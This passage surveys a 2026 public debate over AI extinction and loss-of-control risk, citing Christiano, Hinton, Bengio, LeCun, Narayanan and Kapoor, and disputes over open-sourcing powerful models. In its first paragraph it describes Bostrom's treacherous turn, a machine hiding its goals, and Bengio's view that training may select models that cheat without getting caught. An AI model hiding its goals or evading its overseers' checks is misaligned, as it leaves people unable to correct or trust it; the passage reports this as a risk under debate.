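The warnings became blunter in September, when Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew support from several longtime participants in the debate. Christiano said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*. Hinton told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing everyone within ten years was not unreasonable, though hard to estimate. Bengio wrote that companies' attempts to correct misaligned models might only be rewarding the ones that cheat without getting caught. Bostrom's treacherous turn involved a machine that hides its goals on purpose, but in Bengio's account ordinary training could select for much the same behaviour without any machine planning it.

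That month, Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki, Clark and others also published a paper on an intelligence explosion, a possibility the AAAI panel had doubted in 2009. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”*, Amodei called on the industry to slow down and proposed three steps, the first of which Anthropic would take alone.

LeCun did not change his mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he called Amodei "deluded". On 12 October he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction, and that current systems were not clever enough to control humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports his argument that AI advances gradually in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers cannot suddenly appear, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer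 than building jet aircraft. He had also expected gradual progress in 2015. He now made an exception for mathematics and software, where he accepted that AI does more than reproduce human knowledge. The exception for software is awkward for his argument, because an AI would have to write software to speed up AI research.

Marcus is still a critic too, and so are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that institutions will have time to adapt. This dispute is about speed, like the one over Bostrom's takeoff. Jordan instead objects that superintelligence, though a harmless topic for a café, is "very, very harmful" as the main public debate about AI.

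One of the sharpest practical disagreements is over whether developers should share the code of the most powerful AI systems. It had little precedent in 2015, when companies published most of their methods. Bengio wrote in 2023 that developers should not share the code of the most powerful general systems, and that neutral international organisations should ideally control these systems. He quoted Hinton asking how people would feel about open-source nuclear weapons. In November 2026 TVW quoted LeCun's view that "capture and centralized control of AI" is the biggest threat, because AI will filter all the information people receive. Bengio and LeCun both fear that a few companies will have too much power, but Bengio wants public bodies to restrain them, while LeCun wants everyone else to have the technology as well.

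The worried side is not united either. Hinton does not call himself a doomer and still thinks AI could bring a wonderful future. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that building superintelligence with current methods would go "catastrophically wrong". Many signatories of the July letter work on improving those methods, and asked only for the ability to slow down later. The U.S. government has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement in which intelligence agencies examine new models before release, which is weaker than either group would like.
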